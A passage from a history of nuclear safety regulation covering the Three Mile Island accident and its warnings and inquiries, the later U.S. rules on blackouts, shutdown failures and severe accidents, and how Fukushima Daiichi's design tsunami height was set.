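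The operators' training made the mistake more likely. Instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, a condition known as "going solid", because without the steam cushion a small change in temperature or flow can produce a pressure surge that damages pipes or forces safety valves open. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that the rising level led him to believe the emergency pumps were adding too much water. Falling pressure with a steady temperature was strong evidence of a leak, and the control room had gauges for both. But the operators had learned to judge the amount of water by the pressurizer level, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

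The operators had also checked whether the relief valve was shut. A light on the control panel was off, so they thought the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether electricity was going to the device that opens the valve. It went out when the control system cut the power, although the valve had stayed open. Engineers had added the light in 1978, after the valve opened unexpectedly during testing.

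Two other indications could have exposed the leak. The pipe downstream of the valve was well above 200 °F, the emergency procedure's threshold for suspecting an open valve. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and its outlet often ran hot, so the crew discounted the reading. The escaping water and steam went to a drain tank whose gauges were on the back of the control panels, out of sight of anyone at the main controls. About 15 minutes into the accident, a disc in the tank burst, as designed, under high pressure, and water began to spill onto the containment floor.

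### The main pumps, the melting and the hydrogen burn

For more than an hour, the four pumps of the primary circuit kept the core reasonably cool by pushing a mixture of water and steam through it. The steam made the pumps vibrate badly, and the operators, fearing damage to the pumps or the pipes, stopped two of them at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41. They expected the water to keep moving on its own, since hot water rises and cooled water sinks, but pockets of steam in the upper pipes blocked the flow.

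About 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the total, left the primary circuit in the first 100 minutes. Once the pumps stopped, the steam and water separated, and too little water remained to keep the core covered. Steam, which is a poor coolant, soon surrounded the upper part of the fuel. The cladding overheated and reacted with the steam, producing hydrogen.

At about 6:20 a.m., some 2 hours and 20 minutes into the accident, a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had the crew close the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The leak stopped, but the operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up to full flow. Shortly before 7:00 they briefly restarted one of the main pumps, which sent a slug of water into the core. The hot, brittle fuel at the top shattered and collapsed into a heap. The operators restored a large flow of emergency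 water around 7:20, but this did not stop the damage at once, because water could not penetrate the hard crust that had formed around a mass of molten material. At about 7:45 the crust broke, and some 20 tonnes of molten material poured to the bottom of the reactor vessel without anyone in the control room knowing.

At 1:50 p.m. the operators heard a thud. Hydrogen had leaked from the primary circuit into the containment and caught fire. The pressure in the building jumped to about 28 psi, which set off the water sprays. Several people saw the pressure spike on the chart but attributed it to an electrical fault, and the sprays were turned off a few minutes later. At 7:50 p.m., nearly 16 hours after the accident began, the operators restarted a main pump and the core began to cool steadily.

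About half of the core melted, according to the NRC's *History*, but no major release of dangerous radiation followed. Neither inquiry knew about the melting. Technicians did not lower a camera into the vessel until July 1982, when they found a large cavity where the top of the core had been.

### What the licensing analysis had covered

The plant's licensing analysis included small breaks. Babcock & Wilcox had analysed a range of break sizes, mostly in the main pipes, as the emergency cooling rule required. For the smallest breaks, its engineers relied on the results for larger ones. A larger break drains the reactor faster and leaves less time to refill it, so a plant that kept its fuel below 2,200 °F after a larger break should also do so after a smaller one. This reasoning was sound as long as the emergency pumps ran.

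The analysis of upsets also covered a loss of feedwater. It assumed that the relief valve would open to limit the pressure and close again, and that the emergency feedwater pumps would take over. The analysts calculated this upset separately from a pipe leak. At Three Mile Island, an ordinary loss of feedwater became a leak when the relief valve stuck open. Nobody had analyzed a stuck valve far enough to see that the pressurizer would fill while the reactor emptied.

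The larger gap was the assumption that operators would not interfere with emergency cooling, which would start automatically and run for as long as the core needed it. This was reasonable for a large break, where the important steps are over within a few minutes and nobody has time to interfere, but not for a leak that lasts for hours. At Three Mile Island, as in the earlier fault-tree example, one human mistake disabled both pumps, and the single-failure criterion offered no protection because no component had failed.

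The simulator Babcock & Wilcox used to train operators had the same gap. Before the accident, nobody had programmed it to show pressurizer level rising while pressure fell. Crews practiced the accidents that analysts had worked out, in which level and pressure rose or fell together.

The classification of equipment also followed the list. The relief valve was not classified as safety-related. According to the Kemeny Commission, the industry justified this by saying that the block valve behind it could stop a leak, and justified leaving the block valve unclassified by saying that the relief valve was in front of it. Neither valve therefore had to meet the standards for safety equipment, and neither did the light on the control panel.

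*No Undue Risk*, the NRC's own history of its safety rules, describes the period before the accident in similar terms. Regulators concentrated on dangerous but unlikely accidents caused by hardware failures, and had no comprehensive rules for how plants should operate. This was partly deliberate, because an applicant can submit the design of a pump before a plant exists, but it is much harder to describe in a licence application how a crew will behave.

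### Davis-Besse and the warnings

The same thing had already happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio. The steam generators lost their feedwater, and the relief valve stuck open. The introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an article by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse that day, says the event began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut off the emergency cooling there too.

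Davis-Besse escaped damage because the crew worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve, and because the reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel was producing far less decay heat. Three Mile Island had been running at 97 percent. Derivan argues in his article that the crew at Three Mile Island did what its training required. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is supported by the fact that two crews at different plants made the same mistake 18 months apart.

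Several engineers understood what Davis-Besse meant. Joseph Kelly, whom Babcock & Wilcox had sent to the plant, asked colleagues in November 1977 whether the company should tell its customers not to shut off emergency cooling too early. The department that dealt with customers replied that the operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a much stronger memorandum, saying that the core could well have lost its water and suffered damage if the reactor had been at full power. He proposed that operators keep the pumps on until the water in the reactor was clearly below its boiling point, whatever the pressurizer showed. This instruction would probably have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

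Dunn's colleagues in the customer department did not reject his idea outright, but they worried that an operator who followed it might fill the pressurizer completely and force water through the safety valves, which were not designed for that. In August 1978 the department's manager, Donald Hallman, wrote to another section asking for a ruling. He never got a written answer, and the company sent its customers no new instruction until a week after the accident. The question was fair, but while it was unresolved the company left in place an instruction that its own expert had called dangerous.

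Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, reached a similar conclusion from calculations alone. He studied very small breaks in Babcock & Wilcox plants and found that the pressurizer could appear full when the reactor was not, which might lead operators to turn off the pumps. His employer sent the work to Babcock & Wilcox in the spring of 1978, and the company took about nine months to reply. Michelson also consulted for the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, and committee member Jesse Ebersole had passed Michelson's draft to the agency's staff. A staff note in January 1978 repeated the warning about misleading pressurizer levels, but it went to people who reviewed applications for new plants, and nobody sent it to the plants already running.

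James Creswell, an NRC inspector who covered Davis-Besse, tried to get the agency to act on what he had seen there. In January 1979 he asked for the matter to go to the boards that decided on licences for similar plants. He thought his superiors were moving too slowly, so he met two NRC commissioners, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne, to raise his concerns directly on 22 March, six days before the accident.

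These warnings came from people with different employers and different evidence, a real event had already confirmed the main point, and the remedy was a change of instructions that required no new equipment. Their importance is clearer in hindsight, since a regulator or a large manufacturer receives many warnings that come to nothing. They also did not fit into the regulatory system. The plants met every requirement, the emergency pumps worked, and no calculation in the licence was wrong on its own terms. Dunn could not point to a violated rule, as someone who found a mistake in the large-break calculation could have, because the rules did not cover the problem he had raised.

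### What the two inquiries concluded

The Kemeny Commission blamed the operators for turning off the cooling, and said the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if they had left it on. But it attributed their error to their training, their procedures, the layout of the control room, and the failure of the company and the NRC to learn from Davis-Besse.

According to the commission, the industry and its regulators had developed a "preoccupation" with large breaks, and had come to believe that if a plant could control those, nobody needed to worry about "less important" accidents. A large break develops so fast that automatic equipment must deal with it, while smaller accidents develop slowly and depend on people to respond. The commission added that combinations of minor failures are likely to happen much more often than the huge accidents, and therefore deserve thorough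 study. WASH-1400 had reached much the same finding on small breaks four years earlier, but the commission based its finding on a real accident.

The commission recommended fundamental changes in how the NRC and the industry worked and, "above all", in their attitudes (quoted in Devanney, *TMI Lessons*). It thought that after many years without harm to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction. It wanted people to start from the view that nuclear power is potentially dangerous, and to keep asking whether the existing safeguards were sufficient.

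Rogovin's group was blunter about management, saying that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems", and warning that without basic changes "it could happen again". It also proposed that the NRC rely less on a fixed set of postulated accidents when reviewing designs, and instead use quantitative risk analysis to find the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk and concentrate on those.

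The two reports therefore disagreed somewhat about the remedy. If the problem was attitude, a longer list of accidents would not fix it, because people would come to trust the new list as they had trusted the old one. A better method of choosing accidents might help considerably if the problem was which ones had been chosen. Davis-Besse supports both views. A risk analysis would probably have flagged the stuck valve, but Dunn and Michelson found it without one, and their organizations still did not act.

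### Whether the large break protected the public

Both inquiries started from the view that the accident was intolerable. Devanney points out that the Rogovin report treats this as axiomatic, even though the accident did no detectable radiation harm to the public. If the design-basis accidents were meant to protect people outside the plant, they arguably succeeded. The Kemeny Commission estimated that people within 50 miles received an average dose of about one millirem, and that no member of the public received as much as 100 millirem. The 1962 siting rule allowed 25 rem at the plant's boundary, 250 times that upper figure.

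The containment building did much to limit the accident's consequences. Engineers had designed it to hold the steam from a complete rupture of the largest pipe, an accident that has never happened at a commercial reactor. This gave it a design pressure of 60 psi, which was enough to withstand the hydrogen burn because the burn reached less than half that pressure. Nobody had designed the building for such a burn. The emergency cooling rule limited hydrogen to the amount produced when 1 percent of the cladding reacts, and later estimates suggest that nearly half reacted at Three Mile Island.

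A bounding accident is one so demanding that a plant able to survive it should survive most others. The best argument for choosing one is that many ways of damaging a core lead to the same few conditions, such as high pressure in the containment or too little water in the reactor. Equipment built for an extreme version of those conditions will often help whatever caused them, which matters because nobody can list every cause. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island support this argument. They were designed for a list of accidents that did not include the sequence that occurred there, but they would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them running.

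The 1962 siting rule also looks better after Three Mile Island. Experts had come to doubt that a containment would stay intact around a melting core, but this one did. The rule's assumption about iodine proved pessimistic, since most of the iodine stayed dissolved in water instead of reaching the air inside the building. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from the plant, out of tens of millions in the core. The AEC's refusal to trade containment for better cooling also proved wise, because the cooling failed.

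It is less clear how much of this credit belongs to the large break. About 20 tonnes of molten material collected on the floor of the reactor vessel, and part of the steel reached roughly 2,000 °F for about half an hour. The vessel held, although no design-basis accident had required it to withstand molten fuel. Investigators who later cut samples from it concluded that the debris had cooled much faster than their models predicted. If the vessel had failed, molten fuel would have fallen onto the containment's concrete floor. The Kemeny Commission's calculations suggested that the building and the rock beneath it would probably still have kept in most of the radioactivity, though the commission said it could not be certain.

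The containment walls were strong enough, but radioactivity also escaped by a route that planning for a large break had obscured. The valves that close the pipes passing through the walls were set to shut when the pressure inside reached 4 psi. A large break would have raised the pressure that far within seconds, but the small leak took about four hours. In the meantime, a pump moved contaminated water from the containment floor to a neighboring building that was not leak-tight. Most of the radioactive gas that reached the public came from a line carrying primary water to that building, which the operators needed to control the plant.

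A bounding accident is the worst case for only some quantities. The large break sets an upper limit on how fast water leaves the reactor and how much steam fills the containment in the first minute, but not on how much hydrogen forms, how long the operators must manage the plant, or how misleading their instruments become. The one-square-inch leak at Three Mile Island was worse in all three of these respects. The plant's safety margin therefore depended on which quantities mattered in that accident.

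Whether a containment would survive a hydrogen burn also depended on its design. Engineers can meet the large-break requirement by making the containment big and strong, as at Three Mile Island, or by filling part of it with ice that condenses the steam, which allows a smaller and weaker building. The Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan was already running with an ice containment designed for about 12 psi, which met the same requirement for the same pipe break. A burn like the one at Three Mile Island would have produced more than twice that pressure, and probably more still, because the hydrogen would have been in a smaller space. Such buildings can usually withstand well above their design pressure, so Cook's might have survived, but the large-break analysis could not have shown whether it would.

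## Accidents added to the rules between Three Mile Island and Fukushima, 1979–2010

After Three Mile Island, the NRC kept its existing design-basis accidents. It changed how plants had to operate, and over the next decade it wrote separate rules for a few events missing from the original list. It mostly left severe accidents, in which the core melts or is heavily damaged, to research programs and the plants' owners.

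### Changes in how plants operate

The NRC published an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980 and clarified its requirements in NUREG-0737. Some of the plan's tasks dealt with core damage beyond the design basis (NRC, 1997), and others reviewed the design and operation of existing plants.

Several changes addressed specific failures in the Three Mile Island accident. Emergency feedwater had not reached the steam generators because two valves were closed, so plants adopted procedures for checking the valves after maintenance. Plants whose operators had to start this system by hand installed automatic controls. The NRC also stationed inspectors permanently at every operating plant and created an office to collect reports of small events, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, that could combine into a large accident.

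Davis-Besse had another narrow escape in 1985, when it lost its main feedwater and both emergency pumps started and then shut down automatically. The pumps ran on steam, and some of it had condensed into slugs of water in a long stretch of cold pipe, which made them run too fast. The steam generators had no feedwater for 12 minutes. The owner then added a pump with an electric motor, and the NRC staff proposed that every plant show by risk assessment that its emergency feedwater would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The calculation had to include common-cause failures, maintenance and operator errors, which the single-failure criterion had handled badly.

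The utilities' new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations spent much of the 1980s trying to reduce unplanned shutdowns through better maintenance. The NRC wanted faster progress. It had found that about half of the reports of unusual events involved maintenance, and that maintenance problems caused most failures of safety systems. In 1991 it issued a maintenance rule, which took effect in 1996. Equipment failures declined, but the decline began before 1996, so the rule cannot explain all of it.

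### Procedures based on symptoms

In an emergency procedure based on diagnosis, the crew looks at the gauges, decides which accident is happening, and opens the instructions for it. Those instructions can be detailed because analysts have already calculated how the accident should develop. They are little help if the crew picks the wrong accident or if nobody has analyzed the real one.

In a symptom-based procedure, the crew first checks a few conditions that a safe reactor must meet whatever has gone wrong, such as a stopped chain reaction, enough water covering the fuel, and heat leaving the core. If one of these conditions is not met, the crew acts to restore it and can work out the cause later.

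The leak at Three Mile Island would have gone differently under the two approaches. The pressurizer level rose, which did not match the crew's instructions for a leak, and the crew cut back the emergency pumps.

With a symptom-based procedure, the crew would have compared the temperature of the water with its boiling point at the current pressure. Two minutes in, the pressure was about 1,600 psi, at which water boils at about 605 °F. The water in the reactor was at roughly 580 °F, a margin of only 25 degrees. By five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen to about 1,350 psi and the margin was gone. An instruction to keep the pumps at full flow until the margin recovered would have taken precedence over the pressurizer gauge reading, and the crew would not have needed to know that a valve had stuck open. Bert Dunn had proposed essentially this instruction at Babcock & Wilcox in February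 1978.

Somebody still has to choose which symptoms matter, but that list is shorter than a list of accidents and easier to get right, because all fuel needs water, however the water was lost. The approach also lets crews practice on a simulator with accidents that nobody has named, provided the simulator calculates the physics correctly. Its weak point is that crews have little to go on if the gauges are wrong or have lost power.

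A supplement to NUREG-0737 led to a program for upgrading emergency procedures. In *Station Blackout* (1988), a guide to the blackout rule discussed below, NRC told plants to write their blackout instructions into those procedures.

### Hydrogen and fire

Before 1979, plants controlled hydrogen with recombiners, devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen back into water. These could remove only the hydrogen produced by a little fuel damage. About half a ton of hydrogen burned at Three Mile Island, far more than recombiners could handle.

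In the early 1980s the NRC wrote hydrogen rules for the smaller containments. General Electric's two smallest designs, the Mark I and Mark II, had to operate filled with a gas such as nitrogen instead of air, so that hydrogen would have no oxygen to burn with. Plants with the somewhat larger Mark III design or with an ice containment, like the one at Cook, had to keep hydrogen from reaching dangerous levels. Their owners chose igniters, which burn the gas off in small amounts before it can explode. The NRC left out large containments like Three Mile Island's because it judged that even a big explosion would not damage them. After reviewing the NRC's hydrogen research, the National Research Council concluded in 1987 that the existing requirements made it very unlikely that a hydrogen detonation would break a containment.

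The Browns Ferry fire led to the 1980 fire rule. The rule generally required plants to keep the cables of redundant safety systems 20 feet apart, with nothing combustible in between, and to have automatic fire detection and suppression. Plants also needed a station away from the control room where operators could shut down the reactor. In later tests at Sandia National Laboratories, the 20-foot separation worked only in combination with other protection.

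### Failure to shut down

The argument over whether control rods might fail to go in, which began in 1969, was still unsettled when some failed at Browns Ferry in June 1980. During a routine shutdown of the third reactor there, 76 of the 185 rods did not go all the way in, and it took repeated attempts to insert them. In February 1983 the reactor at Salem, in New Jersey, failed to shut down automatically because its circuit breakers did not open on the signal. Neither event did any damage, but both fit Epler's estimate of the chance of such a failure, 1 in 1,000, much better than General Electric's old estimate of 1 in 400 trillion.

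The NRC issued its rule on failure to shut down in June 1984. It required specific equipment that worked differently from the normal shutdown system, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both. It did not make failure to shut down a design-basis accident, which would have involved pessimistic assumptions and safety-grade equipment. Pressurized water reactors got a separate means of stopping the turbine and starting emergency feedwater, and those built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also got a second way to drop the control rods. In General Electric's boiling water reactors, operators could stop the pumps that drive water through the core, which leaves more steam there and slows the reaction, or inject a liquid that absorbs neutrons.

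Sources disagree about how much the rule achieved. Raughley and Lanik, of the NRC's research office, found that it had reduced the risk effectively. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* calls it "too little, too late" because other measures had already reduced the hazard. The NRC's own history partly supports this view. The risk depends on how often a plant needs to shut down quickly as well as on how often the shutdown fails, and the history attributes a tenfold reduction in risk to plants having fewer unplanned shutdowns. But the NRC had advised plants to reduce those shutdowns when it issued the rule, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of fewer shutdowns.

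### Station blackout and the coping time

Before 1988 no rule explicitly required a plant to survive a station blackout, although the NRC had listed the problem as an unresolved issue by the end of 1975. Research in the early 1980s found that a plant lost its grid connection about once every 10 years, and that the power came back within three hours in 90 percent of cases.

Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start 5 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 400 tries, and the plant has a blackout about once in 4,000 years. A blackout lasting more than three hours comes about once in 40,000 years. If, as in the earlier pump example, 5 percent of each generator's failures also disable the other, the long blackout comes about once in 21,000 years. These figures are rough, but the NRC's much fuller calculations gave a similar result,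 with core damage from a blackout occurring on average about once in 24,000 reactor-years before the rule.

The 1988 rule required each plant to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. *Loss of all alternating current power*, in the eCFR, lists four factors that determine this coping time: how many spare emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses the grid, and how long the grid takes to come back. The 1988 guide turned these factors into a table. The times below, in hours, are those required for a single reactor with two generators of its own, one of which is enough to remove decay heat.

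| Risk of a long grid loss at the site | Generators 97.5% reliable | Generators 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 4 | 8 |
| High | 8 | 16 |

A third generator reduced the times to between 2 and 8 hours.

The site's risk group depended on the layout of its power lines, the frequency of grid failures and the weather. The guide gave a formula for how often severe weather would cut the site off from the grid. The formula added 0.00013 for every inch of snow a year, 0.012 for each storm expected a year with winds of 75 to 124 miles per hour, and a term for tornadoes. Where salt spray could disable the switchyard, it also added 0.78 times the number of hurricanes expected a year.

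An inland site might have 50 inches of snow a year, a storm of that strength every 10 years, and a severe tornado on any given square mile once in 10,000 years. If its power lines leave in more than one direction, the formula gives 0.0065 + 0.0012 + 0.00125, or about 0.009 losses a year, which is one in about 110 years. That would normally put the site in the low group. At a coastal site with the same weather and a vulnerable switchyard, a hurricane every 20 years would add 0.039, and the site would lose grid power about once in 21 years. Unless it could restore power quickly, it would be in the high group. Identical plants with 95 percent reliable generators would then need coping times of 4 hours inland and 16 hours on the coast.

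The owner then had to show that the plant could last that long. The analysis assumed that the reactor had run at full power for at least 100 days, and it covered battery life, stored water, compressed air, leakage from pump seals, and the heat in rooms that had lost their ventilation. Owners could count safety-grade equipment and also ordinary equipment, which had to meet lighter quality requirements. An owner could also install another power source, such as a gas turbine. If tests showed that it could supply the plant within 10 minutes, the rule did not require this analysis.

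The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) compared the rule's results with what the agency had expected. Every plant had a coping time of 4 or 8 hours. The NRC had expected 39 plants to make modifications, and 72 did. The average estimated frequency of core damage from a blackout fell to about once in 100,000 reactor-years, a slightly larger reduction than predicted. The cost was $187 million, against an estimate of $61.5 million, mostly because many owners bought extra generators, which also let them do maintenance without shutting down the reactor.

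The formula for severe weather included snow, wind and salt, but not earthquakes or floods. The guide also assumed that plants following existing standards had already reduced, as far as practical, the single faults that could disable all their generators. According to a later NRC document, the rule assumed that a blackout at a site with several reactors would affect only one of them. These assumptions fit the grid failures that American plants had experienced, but they left out an event that would cut the grid, disable the generators and affect every reactor on the site.

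### The severe accident policy and the safety goals

After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered a general rule on core-melt accidents. It had already begun revising its policy on how environmental reviews should consider such accidents, as NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations* shows, but a safety rule would have gone much further. In 1982 the staff proposed dropping the general rule. The agency's advisory committee, the ACRS, recommended against publishing the proposal, partly because it dropped the rule. NRC's *Proposed Commission Policy Statement on Severe Accidents* (1983) still proposed dropping it. The NRC would address severe accidents when it certified new standard designs and settle questions about existing plants by studying whole classes of them, in place of "unfocused, long-term generic rulemaking".

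In its final 1985 policy, the NRC declared that existing plants needed no further regulatory action on severe accidents unless significant new information raised doubts about their safety. It did not consider a plant-by-plant search for weaknesses necessary to show that a plant was adequately safe, although it later asked for one.

In its 1986 safety goals, the NRC defined "safe enough" numerically. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year. Many industry commenters had asked for 1 percent.

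Both goals count only deaths. If people evacuate in time, an accident that makes a large area uninhabitable adds little to either total. The goals were not binding, but they influenced the cost test that the NRC applied to new requirements.

That test depends on a distinction in American law. Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* explains that the NRC does not consider cost when a requirement is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The agency may also order safety improvements beyond that level, and may consider their cost. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists. No statute defines adequate protection, so the NRC must judge which test applies.

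The NRC justified the blackout rule as an enhancement, using a cost-benefit analysis. It estimated that the rule would prevent 145,000 person-rem of radiation exposure at about $420 per person-rem, the usual unit, which is one rem received by one person. A later review put the actual cost at about $1,050 per person-rem.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the estimated frequency of the accident. In an invented example, a flood would cause an accident with a total dose of 2 million person-rem at a plant with 30 years left to run. If engineers estimate that the flood occurs once in a million years, preventing it would avert 60 person-rem on average and justify spending about $60,000 at $1,000 per person-rem. If the flood actually occurs once in 10,000 years, preventing it would justify spending $6 million. Underestimating a hazard can therefore make a worthwhile fix appear too expensive.

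The Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union happened in 1986, the same year as the safety goals. Its fallout raised radiation at the Three Mile Island site, some 5,000 miles away, to three times the levels measured there during the 1979 accident. Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues write in *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program* that the two accidents drew attention to whether American containments could withstand more than the design-basis accidents they were designed for.

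### What the plant-by-plant examinations found

The NRC asked every owner to use a risk assessment to search its plant for weaknesses. The first round covered events inside the plant, such as leaks and blackouts, and owners submitted most of these studies between 1991 and 1994. A second round covered external events such as earthquakes and severe weather.

In the first round, owners identified and chose to make over 500 improvements. About half were changes to procedures and training, and the rest were to equipment, such as extra generators. In the second round, over 90 percent of owners proposed improvements. Seventy percent proposed strengthening against earthquakes, and 60 percent proposed better fire protection, such as moving important cables. Most owners did not calculate how much safer these improvements made their plants.

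Blackout was still a dominant risk at some plants after the 1988 rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design* attributes 58 percent of the total core-damage risk at Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Millstone 1 in Connecticut to blackout.

Different analysts could reach very different risk estimates. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, in Tennessee, have the same Westinghouse design and the same owner, yet the first calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times more likely. Recalculation reduced the ratio to two, according to another report by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC's review of the blackout rule found eight plants whose risk studies appeared to understate how often the grid failed, by factors of 2 to 39. A study with errors of that size can still find a badly placed cable, but its estimate of total risk is a poor basis for deciding that a plant needs no further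 safety measures.

In December 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a successor to WASH-1400 that analyzed five plants in detail. It concluded that they met the safety goals by a wide margin. For a typical pressurized water reactor, it estimated a nearby person's yearly risk of prompt death at 2 in 100 million, 1/25 of the goal, and the risk of fatal cancer at 2 in a billion, 1/1,000 of the goal. The plants could still meet the goals if these estimates were considerably too low, but not necessarily if the analysis had omitted an important kind of accident.

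### Equipment for large fires and explosions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare equipment and procedures for the effects of an attack, including large fires and explosions. Earlier rules had mostly covered accidents that started with a particular failure inside the plant, such as a broken pipe or a generator that would not start, rather than widespread damage from outside.

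The same equipment could have helped in a blackout that had another cause. But owners had prepared it for attacks, and a flood that caused a blackout could also disable any pumps stored within its reach. In 2011 an NRC task force recommended that owners protect the equipment from extreme natural events and add enough to handle a blackout at several reactors at once.

### Voluntary measures or binding rules

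One argument for leaving severe accidents to the owners was that plants differed. Some had one emergency feedwater pump and others had several, driven in different ways, so a uniform rule would have forced some owners to fix problems they did not have. The examinations produced hundreds of improvements within a few years, while the binding rule on failure to shut down took 15 years and the one on blackout took about 13. In 1979 the NRC formally took up whether debris could clog the drains that feed emergency cooling water back to the reactor, and it was still settling the question in 2012.

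The blackout record is the best argument for requiring safety measures by rule instead of leaving them voluntary. A decade after the NRC had listed the problem, a survey found that only 11 of 78 plants had a formal program to keep their emergency generators reliable. After the rule, all of them did. The 72 plants that made modifications could have made them earlier, and those that bought generators also benefited economically. Owners can also drop a voluntary measure later, and inspectors cannot cite them for a violation if they neglect it. In *Disaster by Design*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that if the upgrades were needed for safety, the NRC should not have waited so long or relied on a cost-benefit analysis.

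The group's main example is the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which lost its grid connection in March 1990 during a refueling outage. Workers had taken apart one of its two emergency generators. The other started but stopped after 70 seconds because of a faulty temperature sensor, which had failed 69 times in the previous five years. The plant had no alternating-current power for most of about the next half hour, and the water around the fuel warmed from 90 °F to about 136 °F before workers got the generator running steadily. The industry had argued that such a coincidence was extremely unlikely, and Vogtle is good evidence against that. It is weaker evidence for a coping-time rule, because the unrepaired sensor was a maintenance problem.

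On balance, the record favors binding rules for hazards that regulators have already identified, since owners left the generators alone for years when no rule required them to act. The voluntary examinations were better at finding isolated weaknesses in particular plants. Neither approach could correct for a hazard that analysts had left out or badly underestimated. Inspectors could enforce the full coping time, but the guide had derived that time from snow, wind and ordinary grid failures, so a plant could comply fully and still have its generators in a basement that might flood.

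## How the tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi was set, 1966–2011

Japan's safety guides called for plant owners to consider tsunamis, but for decades they included no method for calculating how high the water might rise. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on the Pacific coast north of Tokyo. The plant's 1966 permit put the highest tsunami at 3.122 meters, and that was still the licensed figure on 11 March 2011, when a wave of about 13 meters reached the plant.

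### A measurement from one harbor

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO based the plant's tsunami height on the highest water level that a tide gauge recorded during the tsunami of May 1960 at Onahama, a port 50 kilometers south of the site. A magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, caused the tsunami. The wave accounted for about 2.2 meters of the reading, and the tide for the rest. When TEPCO licensed later reactors at Fukushima Daini, its plant 12 kilometers to the south, it added the same 2.2 meters to the average high tide and got a height of about 3.7 meters.

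In the 1960s, engineers in many countries relied on historical records. The usual international practice was to add a margin by raising the magnitude of the largest known earthquake and assuming that it struck as close to the site as possible. The American General Design Criteria required a margin of this kind, but the IAEA found that Japanese practice had not included one. TEPCO used the height of the tsunami that had crossed the Pacific from Chile. Planners did not believe that an earthquake like Chile's could happen off Fukushima, although a second giant earthquake, of magnitude 9.2, had struck Alaska in 1964.

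The site had been a bluff about 30 meters high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 meters for the first four reactors and 13 for the other two. A lower site made it easier to bring in heavy equipment by sea and to pump up seawater, and it put the foundations closer to bedrock. The seawater pumps, which carried the reactors' waste heat to the ocean and cooled most of the emergency generators, stood lower, at 4 meters. The pumps therefore had a margin of 0.9 meters over the design tsunami, and the main buildings had almost 7 meters.

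Water above 4 meters would reach the pumps, and water above 10 meters would reach the buildings, where most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment were in basements. A difference of a meter or so could therefore leave the plant without power. Saji (2014), in *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks*, describes the plant as having a large cliff edge just beyond its design tsunami, meaning that a slightly higher flood would have far worse consequences.

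### The 2002 method and the missing trench

TEPCO did not reassess the tsunami height for 36 years. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for assessing tsunami heights at nuclear plants, and every Japanese utility applied it.

The method divides the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and assigns each a fixed maximum earthquake, taken from a historical event there. An engineer then simulates the sea-floor movement, the wave it would create, and the wave's height at the plant. Nobody knows the exact position and shape of a future fault rupture, so the engineer repeats the calculation many times, varying the fault's position, depth, direction and slope. The highest result is the design tsunami, which must also exceed every historical tsunami recorded or reconstructed at the site.

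TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest tsunami, 5.7 meters, came from a simulation based on the magnitude 7.9 earthquake that struck off Fukushima in 1938, which TEPCO rounded up to magnitude 8. In 2009 TEPCO repeated the exercise with better data on the sea floor and tides and got 6.1 meters.

Changing the details of the faults protects against mistakes about the earthquakes on the list, but not against an earthquake missing from it. The JSCE list contained no source in the deep trench directly opposite Fukushima, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there. But the records TEPCO used went back only a few hundred years, and designers of nuclear plants try to allow for events that happen once in about 10,000 years. A stretch of fault that has been quiet for a few hundred years may be unable to produce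 a large earthquake, or it may not have produced one recently.

The historical magnitudes may also have been too low. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) explains that older magnitude scales level off at around magnitude 8, however large the earthquake. Hiroo Kanamori, who introduced the modern scale in 1977, applied an older scale to the 2011 earthquake and got 8.2 instead of 9.0. On the modern scale, a difference of 0.8 corresponds to a fault movement about 16 times larger.

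Another gap in the method was that it gave the height of the water but no guidance on the force of the wave or the sand and wreckage it would carry.

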